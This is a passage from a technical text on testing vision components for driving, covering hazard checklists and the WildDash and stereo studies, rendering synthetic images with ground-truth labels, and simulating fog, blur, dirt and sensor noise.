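A dataset's coverage of the list matters only if the listed hazards actually make algorithms fail. Zendel and colleagues tested this with six stereo algorithms on the same three datasets. A stereo algorithm looks for the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted, which is its disparity. From this it calculates the distance:

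distance = focal length × distance between the cameras / disparity

With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a disparity of 35 pixels corresponds to a distance of 10 metres. If the measured disparity is two pixels too small, the calculated distance becomes 10.6 metres. At 50 metres, where the disparity is 7 pixels, the same error gives 70 metres. The study counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than two pixels or if the algorithm gave no answer.

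The experts outlined the area of each hazard in the images. The researchers then calculated the share of wrong pixels in four kinds of area, or mask:

- "shape", the outline itself
- "box", a rectangle at the same place
- "rand", a rectangle of the same size at a random place in the same image
- "all", the whole image except its left border

The random rectangles are a control. If small areas had higher error rates simply because they were small, the random rectangles would too, but their rates were close to those of whole images. The rectangles around hazards had rates similar to those of the exact outlines, so testers can often skip tracing the outlines.

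The next table shows the error rate in the outlined areas divided by the rate in whole images. A value of 1.5 means errors were one and a half times as common near the hazards.

| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Census | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| SGBM | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
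| Cross-scale aggregation | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

All 18 ratios are above 1, ranging from 1.05 to 2.23. The KITTI results are the most erratic, probably because of the ground truth. KITTI's distances come from a laser scanner and cover only 46% of the pixels in whole images and 37% in the outlined areas. Reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces disturb the scanner as well as the cameras, so the ground truth is often missing where the hazard is worst. A renderer doesn't have this problem because it computes the distance to a black or shiny surface in the same way as to any other.

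A more serious weakness is that the vision experts who outlined the hazards were looking for difficult areas and may have recognised them from experience, even without the checklist. The random rectangles don't control for this. A second group of experts marking difficult areas without the list would have been a better control. The experiment shows that experts using the checklist can find difficult areas, but not how much the checklist helped. It also pools all the hazards, so it doesn't show that any particular entry causes errors.

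The 2017 journal version repeats the comparison with 100 random rectangles per annotation and adds a significance test. The ratios change slightly, to between 1.07 and 2.31. The test is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Zendel and his co-authors chose because it doesn't assume any particular distribution of errors. For each image pair, they took the difference between the error rates in two kinds of mask. They ranked the differences by size, gave each rank the sign of its difference and added them up to get W. If the masks are equally difficult, positive and negative ranks should roughly cancel out. For N differences,

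z = W / √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1) / 6)

and a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For example, if all ten of ten images had more errors near the hazard, W would be 55 and z would be 2.8.

Comparing outlined areas with whole images gave a z of 9.64 for all six algorithms together. Random rectangles and whole images did not differ significantly (z = −1.10). The value of 9.64 probably overstates the certainty, because it counts the same images once for each algorithm. Testing each algorithm separately avoids this, and five of the six were significantly worse near the hazards. The exception was cross-scale aggregation (z = 0.87). The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but no significance test can correct for how the experts chose the areas.

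### A shorter list and the missing cases

People using the general list interpreted the same entry differently, so in a second paper from 2017, Zendel and his co-authors agreed on one precise sentence for each stereo hazard and merged the duplicates, leaving 117 hazards. They also set stricter rules for what counts as an example. The hazard should affect a reasonably large part of the image, such as 1/64 of it, and valid ground truth must exist there.

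They then examined five families of datasets. Besides Middlebury and KITTI, these were Sintel and Freiburg, which consist of computer-generated scenes, and HCI, which shows difficult road scenes. The five families together covered 48 of the 117 hazards (41%), while KITTI alone covered 14 (12%). KITTI had covered 26% in the earlier study. Its coverage fell, even though the researchers added a newer edition, because the list and rules had changed. Coverage figures calculated from different lists are therefore not comparable.

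Images with hazards were again harder than the rest, including for a stereo method that uses a neural network. The researchers also ranked the algorithms on only 13 hazard images from Sintel, and could tell them apart about as well as with 13 random images. The advantage of hazard images is that when an algorithm fails on one, the hazard is a possible explanation.

Fifty hazards had no example in any of the datasets. The paper divides some of them into borderline and negative cases, a distinction taken from ordinary software testing. A borderline case lies at the edge of the specification, but the component should still give a useful answer. In a negative case, a stereo algorithm can report failure by marking areas as invalid. Positive cases show normal situations, which should cause no trouble.

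The missing borderline cases include a prominent rainbow, a lens hood that blocks the corners of the image, and a lamp that appears on the same image row as its reflection, which can mislead stereo algorithms because they search for matches along a row. The missing negative cases include a cracked lens, a camera between two parallel mirrors, and two cameras that deliver exactly the same image. The classification depends on the application. Heavy rain is a negative case for a detector specified for dry weather, but a borderline or positive case for one that must work all year.

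Many of these cases are awkward to photograph but fairly easy to generate. A scene description can define two parallel mirrors in a few lines, and a renderer can simulate a broken lens. Any listed case missing from the test images can therefore serve as a rough specification for the next image to render.

### Measuring the loss on real driving images

The stereo studies showed that hazards in general are difficult, but a developer also needs to know which ones harm a particular component. Zendel and his co-authors designed WildDash (2018) to measure this on real images for semantic segmentation, in which the component assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. They collected dashcam images from many countries and sorted the relevant hazards into ten groups. They kept the groups broad because finer ones would have contained too few images, and because a photograph often doesn't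 reveal whether, for example, motion or poor focus caused the blur. For every image, they rated each group of hazards as absent, low or high.

The hidden WildDash test set has 141 positive and 15 negative images. The score is the mean intersection over union, averaged over the classes. For each class, the intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the component and the ground truth assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. A network trained on the German-centred Cityscapes dataset scored 64% on Cityscapes images and 15% on WildDash. One trained on 18,000 images from the more varied Mapillary Vistas dataset scored 30% on WildDash.

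To measure the impact of a hazard, the researchers compared the scores for images in which it was absent, low or high. Their published values follow from

impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(absent, low)

although the printed formula appears to have "absent" and "high" swapped. For the Mapillary network, the scores for overexposure were 32.2 (absent), 23.5 (low) and 17.0 (high), so the impact is 1 − 17.0/32.2, or 47%.

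This formula never gives a negative result, so it cannot show when a hazard made no difference and the scores varied only by chance. For occlusion, the images without the hazard scored lowest of the three groups, yet the formula still gives an impact of 5%. Small values are therefore not evidence of harm.

WildDash 2 (2022) is much larger, with 5,032 images. Its task is panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual vehicles and people from one another. The score is panoptic quality. Every predicted segment that overlaps a true segment of the same class by more than half, measured as intersection over union, counts as a match. Then

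panoptic quality = (sum of the matches' overlaps) / (matches + ½ false segments + ½ missed segments)

If a component finds two of three cars, each with an overlap of 0.8, and makes no false detections, its score for cars is 1.6/2.5, or 64%.

The researchers tested two versions of a network. Version A was trained only on Mapillary Vistas, and version B was trained further on a mixture of Mapillary and WildDash 2 images. For each hazard, they also calculated a p-value with the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the scores of two separate groups of images. The p-value is the probability of a score difference at least as large as the one observed if the hazard had no effect. Values below 0.05 count as significant.

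| Hazard group | Loss, WildDash (2018) | Loss, WildDash 2, version A | p | Loss, WildDash 2, version B | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered or altered road surface | 8% | 47% | <0.001 | 21% | <0.001 |
| Rain, fog, snow and other particles | 3% | 30% | <0.001 | 15% | 0.060 |
| Dirt, drops or reflections on the windscreen | 12% | 29% | 0.002 | 26% | 0.003 |
| Underexposure | 34% | 28% | <0.001 | 11% | 0.006 |
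| Blur | 17% | 23% | 0.003 | 16% | 0.059 |
| Overexposure | 47% | 16% | 0.006 | 7% | 0.060 |
| Unusual vehicles or people | 9% | 12% | 0.150 | 6% | 0.112 |
| Visible bonnet | 32% | 9% | 0.069 | 6% | 0.019 |
| Occlusion | 5% | 3% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.117 |
| Lens distortion | 15% | 0% | 0.097 | 0% | 0.091 |

For version A, seven of the ten losses are significant. The paper's text also lists the bonnet loss as significant, but its p-value of 0.069 is above the threshold. Further training reduced most of the losses, especially for covered roads, but had little effect on the problems caused by the windscreen. It raised the overall score on WildDash 2 from 37.6% to 42.2% and lowered the score on Mapillary's own images by one percentage point.

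The hazards rank very differently in the two datasets. Rain, fog and snow barely mattered in 2018 but were among the worst hazards in 2022, while overexposure fell in the ranking. The networks, tasks and scores differed, and the first test set was small. Zendel and his co-authors also suspected that the 2018 particle group was too mixed, since it combined light snowfall with fog and heavy rain. A developer should therefore measure how much each hazard degrades their own component instead of adopting someone else's ranking.

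Lens distortion illustrates a limit of collecting real images. About 9% of the WildDash 2 images have slight distortion, but only 0.1% have strong distortion, because the public videos contained almost none. The loss of 0% therefore does not show how strong distortion would affect the networks. The first WildDash included a few artificially distorted images, but the team left such images out of the second.

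Hazards also tend to occur together on real roads. At night, an image is often dark, blurred by a long exposure and full of reflections from the windscreen. A low score on dark images may be partly due to the blur. In a generated series like the one with the pale coat, only one thing changes, so the tester can separate the causes. But the result depends on how well the program imitates the effect, whereas WildDash measures the loss in performance on images from real cameras.

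### Scoring the negative cases

The 15 negative images in WildDash include an aquarium, a close-up of an anthill, a plain white wall and a street scene turned upside down. The aquarium has nothing to do with driving, but parts of the upside-down street still have obvious labels, so a pixel counts as correct if it is either labelled correctly or marked as invalid. The Cityscapes network scored 7% on these images and the better Mapillary network 27%. On an upside-down street, the Mapillary network labelled the top of the image partly as road and partly as sky. Its confidence was much lower on altered and unrelated images than on ordinary ones, and a developer could use this drop to suppress the output.

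A component that marked every pixel as invalid would get full marks on the negative images but be useless on a road, so the negative score has to be read together with the positive one. WildDash 2 has 144 negative images among the 776 in its hidden test set, enough that guessing would lower a component's score substantially. Version A scored 17% on them and version B 21%, about half their overall scores.

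### Hazards that affect two sensors at once

Many vehicles carry a laser distance sensor (LiDAR) as well as cameras, partly in the hope that one will work when the other fails. To examine this hope, five experts applied the same procedure to LiDAR in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*. They added a location for the laser emitter and parameters for combining individual measurements into a point cloud. They listed 136 LiDAR hazards, each linked to a stereo hazard. Entry 125, the light that is too strong, appears here as a bright source that saturates the sensor, so the laser's signal is lost.

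The team then looked for joint failures in A2D2, a public driving dataset with camera and LiDAR data. Searching its 41,000 images by hand would have taken too long, so they used image classifiers trained on WildDash 2 to pick out 3,455 images with three suspected camera hazards. People then checked the LiDAR data for each image.

| Camera hazard | Images | False alarms | LiDAR unaffected | Slightly affected | Strongly affected |
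|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,691 | 1 | 2,462 | 224 | 4 |
| Particles | 639 | 16 | 197 | 245 | 181 |
| Underexposure | 125 | 31 | 42 | 38 | 14 |

Excluding false alarms, the LiDAR data were also degraded in 68% of the images with particles, many of which show spray from wet motorways. For overexposure, the share was only 8%. Most of the overexposed images had a bright sky, which doesn't reflect a laser anyway. LiDAR is thus a good backup against glare but a poor one against spray. The team didn't check images without a camera hazard, so the study doesn't establish how often the LiDAR data are degraded when there is none.

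Testers who generate both camera and LiDAR data should therefore apply a hazard to both at once. If they add spray only to the camera image, the combined system will look safer than it is.

### What the list may leave out

The main objection to a list made by experts is that it omits hazards they did not imagine. HAZOP reduces this risk by making them consider every combination of parameter and guide word, but they may still leave a parameter out of the model or dismiss a combination too quickly. HAZOP also considers only one deviation at a time. A detector may work in low sun or on a wet road but fail when the two occur together, and such a pair gets onto the list only if somebody thinks of it. Combinatorial tests can help by treating the hazards as parameters and covering every pair.

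Zendel and colleagues reply that the list is not final. They planned to extend it with experience from evaluations, tests and systems already in operation. The 2023 list has 1,470 entries, but it is unclear how many of them are new hazards. The 2017 journal version still reported 947 meaningful entries but already included one numbered 1350, so the two totals may not be counts of the same thing.

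Extending the list from experience also means some hazards will be added only after they have caused a failure. Developers can estimate how much is still missing by checking what share of the failures in real operation matches an existing entry, as they would for a catalogue of driving scenarios.

The list is weakest on the algorithm itself, which its model treats as one location among seven. That suits a hand-written stereo method better than a trained network. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), Qi, Conmy and colleagues also applied guide words to the process of building the network, including collecting and labelling its training data.

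## Rendering the images and computing their ground truth

Suppose the testers of the pedestrian detector want an image of a child running out from behind a parked car. The child is 1.2 m tall and 10 m ahead, and a shop front stands 25 m ahead. The domain model and the sampling supply these positions. To compute the image, a renderer also needs the objects' shapes and materials, the lights and a camera.

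Most renderers represent shapes as meshes of small triangles. The material determines how each triangle reflects light. For a matt surface, the rule is

reflected light = reflectance × incoming light × cos(angle between the light and the surface normal)

The surface normal is the direction at right angles to the surface. If sunlight arrives 60 degrees off the normal, the child's coat reflects half as much light as it would with the sun straight in front. Car paint also has highlights that move with the viewer, so its material needs more data. *Training Datasets Generation for Machine Learning* (2024) describes how much work it can take to model a single object, the satellite ENVISAT. The first images used a model without any reflectance data. For a second version, the team removed manufacturing holes from the model and extracted textures and reflectance from photographs of a mock-up in a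 dark laboratory.

AIT (2014) lists eight parameters for light sources, including number, area, colour spectrum, beam width and polarisation. Most renderers ignore polarisation, so they cannot show how a polarising filter changes reflections on a windscreen.

The camera model converts positions in the scene into positions in the image. For an ideal pinhole camera,

x = f × X / Z and y = f × Y / Z

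Here f is the focal length in pixels, Z is the distance along the viewing axis, and X and Y are the offsets to the right of the axis and below it. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 2 m to the right and 10 m ahead appears 200 pixels right of the centre. If the camera is 1.5 m above the road, the feet are 150 pixels below the centre and the top of the head is 30 pixels below it, so the child is 120 pixels tall.

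One common fisheye lens places a point at f × angle from the image centre, with the angle in radians, where a pinhole camera would place it at f × tan(angle). If f is 1,000 pixels, a point 60 degrees off the axis appears 1,047 pixels from the centre instead of 1,732. The UnrealCV plugin produces only pinhole images, so *OMNISCV* (Berenguel-Baeta, Bermudez-Cameo and Guerrero, 2024) builds fisheye images and panoramas from six of them, one for each side of a cube around the camera. It can also produce masks and depth for the same cameras. Six views from one position are enough only if all light rays meet in a single point. Cameras that look into a spherical or conical mirror don't have such a point, so for these the tool takes views from several positions.

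### Game engines and path tracers

A game engine projects the triangles onto the image and finds which one is in front at each pixel. It approximates most of the light that reaches a surface indirectly, so it can render dozens of images per second. Physically based rendering usually uses a path tracer, which follows many random light paths through the scene for each pixel and averages the results.

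| Effect | Typical game engine | Path tracer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight and sharp shadows | Good | Good |
| Light reflected from nearby walls | Approximate | Good |
| Reflection of something outside the picture | Often missing or approximate | Good |
| Refraction in thick glass | Approximate | Good |
| Motion and focus blur | Usually a filter on the finished image | Good, if switched on |
| Polarisation | Missing | Usually missing |

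"Good" means correct for the scene as modelled, because a path tracer cannot compensate for a wrong material. Many game engines can now trace light paths too, but they trace few and then smooth out the noise.

The noise in a path-traced image falls with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples. *Infinite Photorealistic Worlds using Procedural Generation* (Raistrick, Lipson, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents Infinigen, a program that generates natural landscapes in the 3D software Blender and renders them with 10,000 samples per pixel. Building a scene, which has 16 million polygons on average, and rendering a stereo pair of images takes an average of 3.5 hours. At that rate, one machine would need 146 days for 1,000 pairs. A game engine running at 20 images per second would render 1,000 images in 50 seconds, once the scenes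 had loaded.

A moving camera adds computation because Infinigen builds its meshes for one camera position, with triangles smaller than a pixel. *View-Dependent Octree-based Mesh Extraction in Unbounded Scenes for Procedural Synthetic Data* (2023) reports that rebuilding them is too slow for interactive use even at very low detail, and proposes a mesh that all planned camera positions can share. Similarly, for spacecraft cameras, *Enabling Robust, Real-Time Verification of Vision-Based Navigation through View Synthesis* (2025) reports that renderers such as PANGU and SurRender model light from physical principles and can imitate many optical effects, but are hard to fit into real-time tests.

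Testers can use more than one renderer. NVIDIA's Replicator offers path-traced outputs alongside its other images and labels. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) presents an open-source framework for industrial objects. For the pedestrian detector, a game engine could render every scene, and a path tracer could re-render a sample of those with wet roads or shop windows. If the detector's output differs between the two versions, the testers should path-trace the remaining scenes with wet roads or shop windows.

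### Computing each label

While rendering, the software works out which triangle is visible at each pixel. Most types of ground truth are further facts about that triangle.

A class mask records what kind of object each pixel belongs to. Di Cicco, Potena and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Model Based Dataset Generation for Fast and Accurate Crop and Weeds*, render artificial fields of sugar beet in Unreal Engine 4. To get the mask, they give each object a material that ignores light and glows in the flat colour of its class, then switch off the lights and the anti-aliasing, which smooths jagged edges by blending neighbouring colours. Labelling their real images by hand took 5 to 30 minutes each. For an instance mask, which separates individual objects, every object gets its own colour. Testers must save this mask without lossy compression, because a slightly altered colour may stand for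 a different object.

Depth is the distance to the visible surface, but there are two ways to measure it. Replicator can output the straight-line distance to the camera or the distance along the viewing axis. The ground truth for a stereo algorithm requires the second, because the stereo formula uses that distance:

disparity = focal length × baseline / depth

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.5 m apart (the baseline), the shop front at a depth of 25 m has a disparity of 20 pixels. An algorithm that measures 19 pixels places it at 26.3 m.

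A point on the shop front that appears 600 pixels to the side of the image centre still has a depth of 25 m along the viewing axis, but its straight-line distance from the camera is 29.2 m. If the testers put 29.2 m into the formula, they get an expected disparity of about 17 pixels, and an algorithm that correctly finds 20 appears to be wrong by three.

*UnrealCV* saves depth in a high dynamic range format because ordinary PNG images limit each value to between 0 and 255. Over a range of 65 m, those values would be about 25 cm apart. In a depth image of a scene from the aircraft study, the sky pixels would contain the distance to the sky dome, so the testers should mark them as having no valid depth.

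Raistrick and colleagues compute surface normals by fitting a small plane to the depth values around each pixel, because normals taken directly from the triangles are erratic for fine structures such as grass. Users can set the size of the plane, so the ground-truth normals for a lawn depend partly on that setting. Infinigen also avoids bump maps, which make a flat surface look rough by changing only its shading. A brick wall rendered with a bump map would have grooves in the image that are missing from the depth map.

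For optical flow, the program finds the point in the scene that a pixel shows, follows that point to its position in the next frame, and projects it back into the image. The flow is the new pixel position minus the old one. If the child runs sideways at 3 m/s, the child moves 0.15 m between frames at 20 frames per second. With a still camera 10 m away, this gives a flow of 15 pixels.

Bounding boxes come in three main types. A tight 2D box encloses only the visible pixels, so the program can get its edges from the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest pixels of the instance mask. A loose 2D box encloses the whole object, including hidden parts. A 3D box consists of eight corner points in the scene (NVIDIA, *Visualizing Semantic Data*).

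*UnrealCV* used boxes derived from the mask to test how well a neural network could find a sofa from different viewpoints. Average precision, which combines missed detections and false alarms and is 1 at best, ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint, although people could easily recognise the sofa from all of them.

### Partly hidden objects

The parked car hides part of the child. To measure how much, the testers render two masks of the child from the same camera. In the first, rendered with the full scene, the child covers 900 pixels. In the second, rendered with every other object removed, the child covers 3,000. The visible fraction is 900/3,000, or 30%.

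The second mask should extend beyond the edges of the picture. Otherwise a child half outside the frame would count as fully visible. The fraction alone doesn't determine which part of the child is visible or how large it is. Thirty percent might be a head or a pair of legs, and for a distant child it may be only a few pixels, so a detection requirement should also include a minimum number of visible pixels.

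Replicator reports an occlusion ratio with its boxes, but NVIDIA's *Annotators Information* warns that the value is valid only for objects made from a single mesh and is −1 for all others. A model of a child may well have separate meshes for the body, clothes and hair. If a script keeps every object with a ratio below 0.7, it will keep all such children, even those completely behind a wall. Replicator also draws loose boxes around completely hidden objects, so testers who use these boxes without checking visibility will count missed detections for objects that can't be seen in the image.

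Testers can do part of this check before rendering. *Improving generalization with synthetic training data for deep learning based quality inspection* (2022) describes a program that generates images of defective industrial parts. It renders a view only if at least one part and one defect are visible, because rendering takes the most computation. It also removes defects that it classifies as invisible, so that the image isn't labeled with defects it doesn't show.

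The testers still have to decide how much of a child must be visible before the detector is required to find it. They should fix this limit before the test because it can change the result considerably. Suppose a test contains 100 children:

| Visible fraction | Children | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 20 | 2 |
| 20% to below 40% | 20 | 9 |
| 40% to below 60% | 20 | 15 |
| 60% or more | 40 | 38 |

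The detector finds 64% of all the children. With a limit of 20%, it finds 62 of 80, or 78%. The rate rises to 88% with a limit of 40% and to 95% with a limit of 60%. If the requirement is to find 90%, anyone who chooses the limit after seeing this table can decide whether the detector passes. The limit should depend on when the car has to start braking, which engineers can work out without any test results.

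If the detector finds a child below the limit, this should not count as a false alarm. A simple solution is to exclude the areas these children occupy from the score.

### Pixels with more than one possible answer

In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that every ground truth, including a synthetic one, results from human choices. They recommend constructing several ground truths for the same task and comparing the scores they produce. This is particularly easy with a renderer, because testers can change a labelling rule and recompute all the labels.

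A pixel at the edge of an object may show half child and half shop front. The image can blend their colours, but blending their depths of 10 m and 25 m would give 17.5 m, where there is nothing. To avoid this blending in the optical flow for a test set made from the animated film *Sintel*, Wulff, Butler and colleagues rendered the flow without anti-aliasing and used the motion at the centre of each pixel (*Lessons and Insights from Creating a Synthetic Optical Flow Benchmark*, 2012). This rule is reasonable, but other rules are possible, and the choice matters most for small objects. A rectangle of 100 by 300 pixels has under 3% of its pixels on the border, while one of 10 by 30 pixels has 25%. Testers can check how much the choice matters by scoring the component a second time without a narrow band around every edge.

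Glass is harder because two surfaces are visible in the same place. The child's head may be visible through the parked car's windows, but a mask that treats glass as solid will label the head as car and make the visible fraction too low. Wulff and colleagues made transparent objects opaque, which gave each pixel a single motion. Testers who want to know how well the detector handles glass can't do this, but they can compute the labels once with the glass and once without it. Where the two differ, they must either specify which label they expect or accept both.

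Mirrors and shop windows need a separate rule. A flat-colour mask labels a child reflected in a shop window as window, so detecting the reflection counts as a false alarm. Testers can make a mask of all reflective surfaces and count detections there separately to see how many false alarms are reflections.

Hair and leaves are often thinner than a pixel. Wulff and colleagues made every strand of hair at least two pixels wide so that it would have a clear motion, though they admit that this looks cartoonish. The thicker hair was also lit incorrectly, so they had to correct its lighting by hand in each scene. Di Cicco and colleagues model a leaf as a flat sheet with a picture of a leaf on it, and an opacity mask makes the area around the leaf transparent. If the labelling pass ignores this mask, it labels the whole sheet as leaf. For both hair and leaves, one can check the labels by rendering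 them at four times the width and height. Each original pixel then has 16 smaller ones, and if no object fills most of them, its label is uncertain.

Motion during the exposure also spreads an object over several positions. With an exposure of 20 milliseconds, the running child leaves a smear 6 pixels long, and a mask from the start of the exposure is 3 pixels away from one in the middle. Testers can check the timing of the labels by rendering a small bright ball that moves at constant speed. If the labels are meant to show the middle of the exposure, the ball's mask should lie in the middle of its streak.

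Blender can output depth and other data with an image, but Raistrick and colleagues found that this data is often wrong when there is motion blur, focus blur, noise or a translucent surface. They therefore compute the labels from the mesh with separate code. This also lets users leave water or clouds out of the labels while keeping them in the image.

A label can be correct in every pixel and still follow a different definition from the one used in the component's training data. Suppose the bonnet of a car hides the lower half of a child, and the detector was trained on boxes around whole bodies. The detector returns a box of 40 by 120 pixels, but the test's box covers only the visible half and measures 40 by 60. Their intersection over union is 0.5, so if a match requires more than 0.5, the test counts the detection as a miss even though the box is right by the training definition. Class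 definitions can also differ, for example if the training labels counted a pushchair as part of the pedestrian and the test labels don't.

To find such differences, testers can run the component on scenes that each contain one clearly visible object. If its boxes or masks deviate in the same way every time, the definitions probably differ. The choice of classes can also affect accuracy considerably. In an example from Högberg and colleagues, a classifier of the surface of Mars reached 74% accuracy with 14 types of terrain, while a new classifier trained on the same pixels grouped into five types reached 92%.

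### Bugs that separate the image from its labels

*Sintel* contained several errors that film viewers would not notice. Blender computed the motion of a surface before applying textures that changed its shape, and it did not account for changes in the speed of repeated movements such as a bird's wingbeat. In a few scenes, artists had stacked separately rendered layers in an order that didn't match the geometry, so an object could be in front of another in the image but behind it in the labels. Wulff and colleagues excluded the scenes where this caused problems.

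A subtler error affected surfaces that slope away from the camera. Blender calculated the flow correctly at the corners of each triangle but interpolated between them in the 2D image. For example, suppose a camera 1.5 m above a road moves forward 0.5 m per frame, and one edge of a road triangle runs straight ahead from 5 m to 25 m away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the flow is 33.3 pixels at the near end of the edge and 1.2 pixels at the far end. Halfway between them in the image, Blender's method gives the average, 17.3 pixels. But the point shown there is 8.3 m away and its true flow is 11.5 pixels, so a correct algorithm would appear to be off by almost 6 pixels. Wulff and colleagues changed Blender's code to interpolate in 3D before projecting the result.

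Current tools have bugs too. On NVIDIA's developer forum, users reported wrong bounding boxes in December 2024 and missing labels on duplicated objects in April 2025. In May 2025, NVIDIA fixed an error that could make Replicator save every frame even when the user had told it not to. Testers who match images to scene descriptions by counting files can pair images with the wrong ground truth when there are extra frames.

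Timing errors can also occur when a program renders the image and the mask one after the other. If the scene advances by one frame in between, the running child's mask is 15 pixels out of place, more than half the child's average width in the image. To detect this, testers can render the mask both before and after the image and check that the two masks are identical.

Other checks use known answers. If the front face of a one-metre cube is 10 m ahead, it should be 100 pixels wide and have a disparity of 50 pixels. The number of labelled objects should match the number of visible objects the program placed in the scene. For optical flow, testers can move every pixel of one frame along its flow and compare its colour with the next frame. This works best on images without shading, where a surface keeps the same colour as it moves. Wulff and colleagues provide such a version of *Sintel*, in which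 the colours match everywhere except where one object hides another. Testers should repeat these checks after every software update. They should also lay the labels over a random sample of the final images to look for errors the calculations missed.

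## Adding noise, blur, fog, lighting change and occlusion

A rendered image of the child running out from behind the parked car has none of the sensor noise, dirt or compression errors found in camera images, and often no fog or blur. Testers can add these effects to the finished image, choosing them from the hazards on their list. A degradation applied to an existing image at a set strength is called a corruption. Using corruptions, testers can render the scene once and produce a series of images that differ only in, say, fog density.

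### The order of the effects

Light reaching a real camera passes through the air and then the lens before the sensor measures it and the electronics compress the result. Software has to add the effects in the same order.

| Step | Effect | Physical cause | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occluder | An object blocks the view | Share of the target hidden |
| 2 | Fog | Droplets scatter light | Visibility in metres |
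| 3 | Defocus and motion blur | Wrong focus, movement during the exposure | Width of the blur in pixels |
| 4 | Lens dirt | Particles near the lens block and scatter light | Share of light blocked |
| 5 | Exposure | The sensor collects more or less light | Factor on the light |
| 6 | Photon and read noise | Photons arrive at random, electronics add errors | Photons per pixel, read noise in electrons |
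| 7 | Clipping and tone curve | The file has a limited range of values | Brightest value recorded |
| 8 | Compression | The encoder discards fine detail | Quality setting |

Steps 1 to 6 need linear values, which are proportional to the amount of light. Ordinary image files don't contain them, because cameras store brightness on a curve that gives dark tones more of the 256 available values. Testers should therefore save the render in a linear format that also keeps values brighter than white.

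Applying effects in the wrong order can nearly cancel one of them. Suppose a blur spreads each point evenly over 25 pixels, and a one-pixel headlamp is 50 times as bright as white. After the blur, 25 pixels are twice as bright as white, so the camera records a solid white disc. If the software clips the lamp to white before blurring it, each pixel gets only a twenty-fifth of white, leaving a faint smudge. If the software adds noise before the blur, the blur removes most of it, because averaging 25 pixels reduces independent noise to a fifth.

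*TestifAI* calculates how many tests the order of effects can add. Three effects with six levels each, including zero, give 216 combinations, or 916 if every order counts as a separate test. In a camera, the effects occur in only one physical order, so testers who keep to that order don't need the other 700.

### Occluders and fog

To paste an occluder, the software calculates

new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × occluder

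where m is 1 inside the occluder, 0 outside and in between at its edge. Testers should measure the strength as the hidden share of the target, since a patch that covers 1% of the image can hide a distant child completely. A common mistake is to leave the masks and depth map unchanged. Pasted objects also tend to have the wrong lighting and no shadow, so with a rendered scene it is usually better to put the occluder into the scene itself.

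Fog weakens the light from an object and adds light of its own:

new pixel = t × old pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, with t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance, t is the share of light that gets through, and β measures the density of the fog. Meteorologists usually define visibility V as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which gives β = 3.0/V. With a visibility of 100 m, β is 0.03 per metre, so about 74% of the light gets through from an object 10 m away, 47% from 25 m, and 22% (e^(−1.5)) from 50 m. Some authors define visibility by 2% contrast, which would reduce the share at 50 m to 14%, so testers should state the definition along with the visibility.

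The usual mistake is to add the same grey layer to the whole image. A layer that lets through half the light is correct at 23 m, but too thick for everything nearer and too thin for everything farther away. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made the fog for their ImageNet-C benchmark from randomly generated cloud patterns. Ordinary photographs have no depth map, so this fog can't thicken correctly with distance. A renderer supplies the depth, but testers should use the straight-line distance to the camera, not the distance along the viewing axis, and treat the sky as infinitely far away. The formula leaves out the glow around lamps in fog, which matters at night.

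### Blur and dirt

A lens focused at the wrong distance spreads each point into a disc:

disc diameter = aperture × f × |1/focus distance − 1/object distance|

If a lens with a 3 mm aperture and a focal length of 1,000 pixels slips to a focus distance of 0.5 m, it spreads each point on a child 10 m away over a disc 5.7 pixels wide, with an area of about 25 pixels. Many programs use a Gaussian blur instead, which fades gradually, whereas a real disc has a fairly sharp edge. They also tend to blur everything equally, although a point on the car's bonnet, 1 m from the lens, should spread over a disc only 3 pixels wide.

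For sideways motion, the length of the smear is

smear = f × speed × exposure time / distance

This gives the 6-pixel smear of the running child from the rendering example. Applying the same smear to the whole image is roughly right for a camera that turns slightly, but here it would also blur the parked car. Averaging several renders from different moments of the exposure avoids blurring the car.

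To simulate dirt on the lens or windscreen, the software multiplies each pixel by the share of light that gets past the dirt, then adds the light that the dirt scatters. The specks should be blurred because the dirt is far out of focus. By the defocus formula, a speck 5 cm from a lens focused on distant objects has an edge about 60 pixels wide. In a video, the dirt must stay in the same place while the scene moves behind it. This method can't reproduce the way water drops bend light.

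### Exposure and noise

Changing the exposure means multiplying the linear values by a factor, but many programs multiply the stored values instead. On the sRGB curve, doubling the light turns a mid-grey of 128 into 175, whereas doubling the stored value turns it white. Changing the direction of the light moves the shadows, so testers have to render the scene again.

Less light also means more noise. Photons arrive at random, and if a pixel collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

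N / √N = √N

Suppose white corresponds to 1,000 photons and the child's coat is a tenth as bright. The coat gives 100 photons per pixel with a typical error of 10, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 10. With a quarter of the light, it gives 25 photons with an error of 5, and the ratio halves to 5. Dividing the brighter image's pixel values by four also divides the error by four, to 2.5, so the ratio stays at 10. A component that adjusts brightness before detecting pedestrians can undo this change almost completely. Dimming the pixel values is therefore too easy a test, especially on a rendered image that had no noise to begin with.

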